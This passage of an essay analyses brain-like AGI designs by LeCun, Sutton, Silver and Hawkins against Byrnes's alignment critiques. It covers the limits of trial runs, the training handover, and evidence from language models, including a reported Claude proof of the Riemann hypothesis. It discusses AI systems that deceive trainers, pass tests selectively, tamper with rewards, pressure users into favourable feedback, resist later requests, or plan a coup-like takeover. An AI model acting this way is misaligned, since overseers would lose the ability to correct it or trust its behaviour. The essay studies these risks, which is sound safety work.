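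LeCun has since left Meta, and AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is developing world models. The lab could make a lot of progress on prediction without anyone deciding what belongs in the intrinsic cost.

### Sutton's many predictions

Sutton's designs learn the way the brain is presumed to learn but copy very little of its anatomy. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski set out twelve steps towards an agent that learns continually from its own experience, without a separate training phase.

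Such an agent would hold much of its knowledge as predictions learned by the TD rule. In an earlier experiment, Joseph Modayil, Adam White and Sutton had a robot learn thousands of predictions about its own sensor readings, from a tenth of a second to eight seconds ahead. An ordinary laptop could update all of them ten times a second. This resembles Byrnes's bank of predictors and shows that learning many predictions can take little computing power. But Byrnes's predictors send their scores to hand-written code, which can turn a thought into a reward, whereas Sutton's agent would use its predictions as knowledge and receive its reward separately.

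His more recent OaK architecture (for "options and knowledge") is a proposal for how an agent could build up more abstract ideas. An option is a learned way of behaving that includes a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It constructs a new feature of its situation, such as being at a lift door.
2. It sets itself the subtask of reaching a state with that feature.
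3. It learns an option that accomplishes the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward comes along the way.
5. It uses the model to plan in larger steps.

Each subtask includes the main reward. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point a second, and the subtask adds a bonus of 20 for stopping at the lift door. A clear route takes 12 seconds and is worth 20 − 12 = 8. A shorter route takes 9 seconds, but the robot knocks over a trolley and loses another 10 points, so the route is worth 20 − 9 − 10 = 1. The robot therefore learns the clear route.

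An OaK agent would therefore form many goals that no programmer wrote, all tied to one reward. This protects against subgoals that would reduce the agent's reward, but it doesn't protect anything the reward leaves out. For example, if the reward doesn't penalize the robot for frightening a passer-by, none of its subtasks will either.

Sutton's design takes the reward as given, so it comes with no claim that the agent would be safe. The values of systems built at Oak Lab, which he founded in 2026, would depend on who writes the reward, and the architecture doesn't specify that.

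### Whether AIs should succeed people

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

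Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether AIs are really threatening us, since "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton is willing to reason about the abilities of future AIs from their algorithms, and could reason about their motives in the same way. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship, and overlooks a third, which is to build AIs that care about people.

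Sutton says he isn't arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes believes him. Byrnes thinks Sutton counts extinction as a drawback but would still prefer the risk to the dictatorship. Sutton's four steps concern only who will have power. Someone could accept all of them and still care a lot about how the new holders of power treated everyone else, which would depend on their reward.

The same talk questions the assumption that AIs wouldn't cooperate with us. Byrnes answers that European colonists could have profited from trading with Native Americans, but they profited more from killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. If AIs cooperated with us only because it was profitable, they would stop when it no longer was. Byrnes also doubts some people's suggestion that a society of kind AIs would outcompete a society of ruthless ones. AIs could cooperate without kindness, for instance as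 many copies of one system. In any case, kind AIs could compete only if somebody knew how to build them.

Another objection is that choosing an AI's reward would infringe its autonomy. Byrnes points out that he was born with drives he never chose, including the ones that led him to love his children, and he still considers himself free. Programmers also have to choose some reward, because the AI has none until they write it.

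### Rewards drawn from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton do say where the reward should come from. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years, with a world model that predicts the results of their actions. For example, a health assistant might predict how someone's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a local gym.

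Silver and Sutton want to replace what they call human prejudgement with "grounded" rewards, which are based on measured results. For example, an agent that writes cake recipes would be rewarded when someone eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, rather than when an expert reads the recipe and approves it. Prejudgement limits the agent to ideas that the expert already appreciates. Grounded signals could include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits or the strength of a new material.

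A single signal wouldn't make an assistant that can help with anything its user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. The combination is gradually adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the upper level and the grounded signals as the lower.

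With invented numbers, "improve my fitness" might start out as one point for each hour of sleep and one for each thousand steps. The user soon complains of exhaustion, so the network changes the weights to 3 and 0.5:

| What happens in a day | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy routine | 8 | 10 | 18 | 29 |
| Too much exercise | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
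| The step counter is on a paint shaker | 8 | 100 | 108 | 74 |

The complaint fixes the first mistake, because the healthy routine now scores higher than the exhausting one. The paint shaker from Byrnes's reply scores higher than both routines, before and after the complaint. If the network dropped steps and counted only sleep, the assistant would score highest by drugging the user. Byrnes grants that the network could choose among combinations of a hundred signals, but he calls the arrangement "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because he expects every combination to be dangerous if a capable agent maximized it.

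A user would presumably notice a step counter on a paint shaker and complain again. This kind of correction, like the usual debugging loop, stops working once the system can plan around it. If the agent plans by the current combination of signals, it has a reason to stop the user from changing that combination. If it plans by the user's feedback, a possible interpretation suggested in a footnote to the chapter, it has a reason to pressure the user into giving favorable feedback.

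### The safety case for experience

Silver and Sutton admit that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make the agent harder to interpret. They also claim three safety benefits.

One is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change and notice when it is causing concern or distress. This is true, but noticing distress doesn't make an agent care about it.

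Silver and Sutton also suggest that people could correct a bad reward function step by step. In the well-known thought experiment where an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and Silver said on a podcast that he didn't want to claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that if the reward depends on signs of distress, the agent can raise its reward by changing those signs.

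The third is that physical experiments, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow down any AI that is improving itself. But this delay wouldn't apply to mathematics and programming, which need no laboratory and which a self-improving AI would probably use heavily. The chapter itself gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system.

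Short-term rewards, such as fitness over the next hour, would limit the danger, but they would also rule out long-term plans, which are much of the design's appeal. Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method designed to restrict such plans. Those researchers want to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton present such strategies as an advantage.

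A reader of Byrnes's reply argued that if AIs doing research earned reward for work that only looked good, they would fill their papers with results that didn't hold up. Progress would then stall until somebody learned to write better rewards, so the problem might delay its own arrival. Byrnes answered that people can hold back the reward until they know the work succeeded, as in his plan for the reward button. Anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The reader thought that waiting for human judgement would lose most of the value of automation. I mostly agree with Byrnes, since companies already pay for plenty of work that they can judge only afterwards, but the reader's point would apply to research whose flaws take years to appear.

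Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Neither Sutton nor Silver seems to have published the pseudocode Byrnes asked for, which would specify a reward function that others could try to break.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment. In September it added six people whom it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. Three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The British government has invested through its Sovereign AI programme. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company's agreement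 with Google Cloud for computing power.

The company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which Huang and Lin announce their firm Sequoia's investment, describes the superlearner as a system that, without pre-training, discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs.

A superlearner would therefore lack the restraint that Byrnes thinks language models get from imitating people. It would also have to learn what human distress looks like before feedback about distress could correct it, whereas a language model already knows a good deal about this from text. But a system that began in simulations, knowing nothing about people, might be easier to contain for a while because it wouldn't know anything about its designers.

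Ineffable does not appear to have published a detailed safety plan. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Byrnes gives him some credit for taking the subject seriously.

### Hawkins's cortex without drives

Hawkins's theory follows the anatomy of the cortex more closely than the other designs do. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposes that the human cortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns models of objects. A column that receives touch from one fingertip learns to predict the next sensation as the finger moves over a coffee cup. The learning signal is the difference between the predicted sensation and the actual one. To identify an object, many columns in effect vote on what it is.

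Hawkins's theory leaves out most of what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. Hawkins argues that an intelligent machine doesn't need the drives and emotions of the older parts of the brain. He compares a model of the world to a map, which can be used to find a route but has no goals. In his view, a machine with a cortex would be dangerous only if its designers gave it dangerous motives.

Hawkins is right about the map, since predictive learning alone supplies no preferences. But a machine that acts has to choose one predicted future over another, and it needs some standard for choosing. Hawkins accepts this and writes that designers would have to supply goals, along with some functions of the older brain. His safety claim therefore depends on designers choosing the goals well, a problem Byrnes considers unsolved.

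Even learning a good map requires some choice about where to look. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, has built a system called Monty that learns objects by moving a sensor over them. If the sensor's readings fit both a mug and a bowl, Monty can move the sensor to where the handle would be. Its programmers built in this preference for informative movements. The preference is harmless in Monty, but a far more capable system with a strong preference for gaining information would raise the same worries as any other curious AI.

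Hawkins also considers a machine that pursues a goal its owners didn't really intend. He thinks this would require two unlikely things: the machine would have to accept the first request and then ignore later ones, and it would have to control enough resources to stop people from interfering. Control of that many resources may indeed be unlikely for a long time. But instrumental convergence predicts that a machine that wants to carry out the original request will ignore later ones. Hawkins doesn't explain how designers could make a machine whose cortex starts out empty want to stop when asked.

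Someone who used such a system only as a map, asking it for predictions and choosing the actions themselves, would avoid much of this. That might be a good way to use a predictive cortex, but the system could not then run a company or a laboratory without supervision.

### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain, uses expectations in place of a separate reward. An agent has a model of what it will observe, and it acts to make its observations match what it expects. Its designer gives it a preference by making the preferred observation highly expected. Suppose an agent expects to feel warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. It tries to minimise surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of an observation's probability. Surprise is about 0.1 for feeling warm and 2.3 for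 feeling cold, so the agent goes indoors. It also favours actions that reduce its uncertainty, which works much like curiosity. The 0.9 functions as a reward, and somebody has to choose it. An agent designed this way prefers certain observations, not the conditions that normally produce them, so one that expected to see a tidy room could satisfy itself with a photograph of one. Byrnes, a critic of the theory, prefers to keep predictions and desires separate, since a person can fully expect to be cold all night and still want to be warm.

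### The designs side by side

| Design | What it predicts | Where its values come from | Likeness to the brain | Safety claim | Main objection | Has anyone answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (2022) | Future states of the world, in abstract form | Fixed cost written by programmers, plus a critic trained on it | Modules inspired by the brain | Fixed guardrails keep it controllable | Nobody has written a cost that produces kindness | Only in general terms |
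| Sutton's OaK | Sensor readings, rewards and the results of options | A reward that the design takes as given | Shares the learning method | None | Subgoals ignore whatever the reward omits | The design doesn't address it |
| Silver and Sutton (2025) | Results of the agent's actions, including reward | Signals from the world, which user feedback reweights | Shares the learning method | Users can correct a bad reward gradually | A capable agent could control the feedback | Sutton replied on X, but without a reward function |
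| Hawkins (2021) | The next sensation as a sensor moves | Goals that designers add | Close model of the cortex, few drives | A model of the world has no goals | Useful planning needs a source of value | He leaves it to the designers |
| Active inference | The agent's own observations | Preferred observations that designers choose | Theory of the whole brain | Varies | Preferences do the job of a reward | The designer still has to choose them |

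## What trial runs and language models can show about safety

None of these designs has been proven safe, so a company that built one would have to learn much about its safety by running it. A trial run is informative only if a badly motivated system would behave differently during it from a well-motivated one.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has the motives it intended, and that a system with those motives always passes a certain test. A system with other motives passes 20% of the time if it can't plan around the test, and 99% of the time if it understands what its programmers are looking for.

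| Tests passed in a row | Chance the system is good, if bad ones pass 20% of the time | Chance the system is good, if bad ones pass 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 50.8% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 52.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long record of good behaviour can be almost no evidence of safety. A failure would still reveal a bad system, because a good one never fails this test.

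### The debugging loop

Researchers today usually debug an agent by watching what it does, correcting its reward or training environment, and training it again. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives examples of loopholes that AI programs have found. One program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Another, meant to recognize images, worked out their labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. These faults did little harm because people noticed them and neither program tried to prevent a fix.

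The loop stops working once a system can plan around a repair, and Byrnes expects this failure to be sudden. He compares it to a coup, which people seldom attempt until they are fairly confident it will succeed.

The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because many coups fail. A system just beginning to plan might misjudge its chances and try to deceive people too early, which would give the company some of the best evidence it could get. But the company might respond by adjusting the reward until the attempts stopped, which could teach the system to wait. There might also be little time for early attempts. In an interview from about February 2026 with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said he expects brain-like AGI to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

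Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more confident about faults that people can see. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect developers to fail if they only have to train away "easily detectable behavioral issues". The essay argues that they could fail even then, unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. Byrnes would dispute Hubinger's condition, because he expects a capable planner's faults to be hard to detect.

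### The handover during training

The designers depend on the system being too weak to interfere with its training until they can depend on it to accept correction.

Suppose a system comes to accept correction after 30 days of training and becomes able to deceive its trainers after 40. The designers have ten days to spare. If a better learning algorithm lets the system deceive them after 25 days, but it still takes 30 days to accept correction, the same training plan fails. Nobody knows how to predict either date. Once the system can deceive people, its good behaviour no longer shows that it accepts correction.

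Byrnes wants engineers to build secure, isolated test environments for this stage. These environments would give the trainers more time, because a system that could already deceive people might still be unable to escape.

Even a successful handover wouldn't show that the system would stay safe, because it would go on learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes open-ended learning as generating ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on them. After a year of this, the system could consider plans that would have made no sense to it when it was tested. Even if it had good intentions during the test, it might by then have become, in effect, a different system.

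Byrnes doubts that a slightly weaker AI, which the company already trusts, could supervise the stronger one. If the stronger system has spent six months developing a start-up, its decisions depend on everything it learned in that time. He argues that checking one decision in a thousand would be hardly any easier than repeating the whole project. The supervisor would also have to learn the same new ideas, which might change its own motives.

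He probably overstates how much a supervisor needs to know. An auditor can spot a forged invoice without being able to run the business. But a supervisor would find it much harder to judge a decision that looks harmless by itself and does damage only as part of a long plan.

### Alignment and safety

Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if its motives are the ones its designers intended, and safe if its actions cause no catastrophic accident. An AGI can be aligned without being safe. For example, people might ask one to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the design would make nuclear weapons easier to build. The AGI sincerely tries to help and gives them the design, which leads to disaster.

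An AGI can also be safe without being aligned. Its designers could seal it in a box with no connection to the outside world, sink the box in the ocean, and later burn it unopened. Sealed this way, even an AGI that wanted to kill everyone would do no harm, but it would also be useless. If people read its answers and built things from its blueprints, it could affect the world through them.

A trial run directly tests safety only under the conditions of that run. If a system behaves well in a box, its designers have tested the system and the box together, and to predict what it will do outside, they need to know its motives. Byrnes thinks alignment and safety nearly coincide for brain-like AGI. People could ask a well-meaning AGI to help them foresee accidents, but the restrictions needed to make a hostile one safe would leave it little useful work to do.

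### Why Byrnes discounts the record of language models

Developers have already run a very large trial on language models, and many people find the results reassuring. Liron told Byrnes that after using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, he was giving up his belief that it would be hard to make an AI do even a simple task without trying to take over. The agent worked for a while, finished the job and waited for the next instruction.

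Byrnes agrees that Claude seems nice and counts this as some evidence about Claude, but not about a planner trained by reward. Most people have social drives, so when somebody is kind, we can usually assume that they aren't secretly planning to betray us. Byrnes thinks we can make much the same assumption about a model that imitates human text. But if a planner without social drives watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns only that queuing is a way to get ice cream, and doesn't acquire any wish to fit in or wait its turn.

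The argument depends on how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. Byrnes puts the share at 99%, and illustrates it with made-up chances that a model will find a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of finding the proof | Times the chance has doubled since the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | |
| After imitating text | 0.1% | 156 |
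| After training on human approval | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 5 |

Measured in doublings, imitation provides about 95% of the improvement in his example, but the last two stages make success 300 times as likely. Suppose that after imitating text, a model solves one problem in a thousand by deceiving its examiner. If training also made that method 300 times as likely, the model would use it 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore change a model's character a great deal even if it added only a little to its abilities.

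Byrnes himself makes a similar point with a diagram. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that after imitation, 60% of a model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, 3% is nice only until a chance for betrayal comes up, and 37% is rude or incoherent. Training on human approval removes the 37% but can't separate the two kinds of nice behaviour, which grow to about 95% and 5%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects the behaviour that is only nice until it can betray to grow at the expense of the rest. He doesn't know whether better training could prevent this.

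Language models and brain-like AGI may also fail differently. If developers push a language model too hard towards human approval, it may start repeating the same word, which does little damage and is easy to notice. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI with a bad reward to pursue the wrong goal competently, in which case its designers would have no comparable warning.

### The case for taking language models as evidence

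One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so older papers about the importance of imitation may soon be out of date. In the interview, Byrnes cited a paper in which models could usually find the same answers before this training, given a thousand attempts. That would mean reinforcement learning had doubled the chance of success on each attempt about ten times. He admitted that researchers outside the big companies may not know the latest methods.

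The same reader suggested that planners built on top of imitation might keep human-like goals even as they became superhuman. If so, the good behaviour of language models would also be relevant to planners, at least those that start from human text. It would be less relevant to a design like Silver's superlearner, which starts without human text.

If language models reach AGI first, evidence about them will matter whether or not it applies to brain-like designs. Byrnes doubts that language models will get there first, because he thinks they can't keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge for years. He says a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it doesn't learn the general process by which the person improved.

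One reader of the interview proposed getting around this by having a million copies of a model each work for a week, then using their experience to help train the next model, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that the models would also learn to repeat their own mistakes, become confident in them and get worse over time. Another reader thought this could be avoided by checking the work, through experiments or human review, before any model trained on it.

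### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics, where work can be checked very well, has provided the hardest test so far of Byrnes's claim that language models can't work things out far beyond what people know. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The attempt, which the company reported in August, failed but improved a longstanding result on a related problem. In September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in several other fields.

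On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that by the next day, after computer checks, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library had full confidence in the proof.

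Claude had no existing proof to imitate. If its ability comes mostly from imitation, then the broad version of Byrnes's claim, that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, is wrong. Nine months earlier, he had said that language models struggle more the further they go beyond what any human has done.

The proof doesn't refute his narrower claim, which is about language models inventing whole fields of knowledge over many years with no outside help. Before the proof, while discussing the interview, he had already specified that human mathematicians did this without proof assistants (software such as Lean). Claude worked with both Lean and a human mathematician.

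But the proof does weaken his reason for thinking the task impossible. He argued that new knowledge has to be either in the model's context (the text it is currently working with) or in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He thought the context would become overloaded and errors would build up in the weights. A library of checked proofs is a third place to keep knowledge. It can keep growing, and the computer rejects invalid steps. This approach may not help much with founding a company or developing a scientific theory, since no program can check those step by step.

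The proof alone doesn't show whether Claude found it mainly through imitation or mainly because of reinforcement learning, but either explanation would require Byrnes to revise his view. If it was mainly imitation, then imitation can achieve much more than he thought. If it was mainly reinforcement learning, then language models already depend on the kind of training he expects to make them ruthless, and he should worry about them more.

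TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes Claude's proof as unreadable to humans. People could trust it anyway, because Lean checks whether each step follows, regardless of why Claude chose it. No comparable check exists for motives. If an AGI produced a 250,000-page plan to run the economy, no program could check whether the plan was good for people.

### Whether language models stay cooperative

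In 2025, Byrnes cited reports from heavy users that models trained on checkable answers lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. He attributed some of this to faulty tests that a model could pass by cheating. By February 2026, he thought companies had learned to limit the damage. He also said that a company could probably improve a model's abilities somewhat with reinforcement learning if it very carefully limited the amount.

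Some evidence supports the optimists. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire found little sign of cheating in the model they rewarded for correcting its false claims. In the experiment Turner cites, a Claude model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials, which also suggests that extreme cheating can be rare.

Milder cheating, usually called reward hacking, is harder to dismiss. In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that Claude Code won't just delete all the code in a file if you ask it to remove the memory leaks, but added that it sometimes might. Turner also accepts that models find unintended ways to pass tests much more often than they tamper with their reward. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to encourage this behaviour, so it somewhat supports his view. But a model that cheats on a programming test may have no plans beyond the test. The step from small violations to a secret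 bid for power is still the weakest part of his argument.

Byrnes and his critics both expect a model to finish most jobs as asked when people will check the result, so ordinary helpfulness doesn't settle their dispute either. They disagree about what the model would do after much more reinforcement learning, if it could gain a lot and had no chance of getting caught.

### What Byrnes has said since, and when he expects brain-like AGI

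Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In the interview he withdrew the word because it implies they will stop improving at everything, whereas even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now says they will never match a human brain in some abilities. He also conceded that their recent progress would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to make a prediction, and said he hadn't yet installed a programming agent.

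His overall pessimism hasn't changed much. When Liron pressed him for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, he reluctantly said 90%, with many caveats. He was less sure whether language models alone could take over the world. He leaned towards no, then said maybe he should just say he didn't know.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, he wrote that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between about 2031 and 2051, but that it might take less than 5 years or more than 25. He ended with "Shrug". He gave no new date in the interview, and he doesn't appear to have changed the forecast since the Riemann proof.

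Byrnes's forecast is so loose that it is hard to refute. The proof isn't direct evidence for or against it, because he expects brain-like AGI to need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. But if AI systems can solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis, they may also help researchers find those algorithms, which is a reason to give more weight to the early end of his range.

### Observations that would favour each side

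Byrnes has suggested testing whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. In January 2026 he thought language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He has also suggested a much cheaper test, which uses a strange new programming language kept off the internet. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing one, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was.

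| Observation | Would favour Byrnes | Would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|
| A language model uses a programming language it has never seen | It stays worse than the inventor, even with practice | It catches up and builds on what it has learned |
| Language models run a company for years | They keep needing people to set tasks and fix problems | They reach $1 billion a year by themselves |
| A language model learns from its own work for a long time | It gets worse, or gets better but more ruthless | It gets better and keeps its good character |
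| Developers increase reinforcement learning and keep the imitated text the same | Cheating rises when the model thinks nobody will notice | Cheating stays rare |

The first two tests are about ability. Success at either would make it more likely that language models reach AGI first, but wouldn't show that they were safe. The last two are about motives, and a company could start on the last one now. It would train several copies of a model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then give each the same tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat. The main difficulty would be making sure the copies with the most training weren't simply better at recognizing the test.
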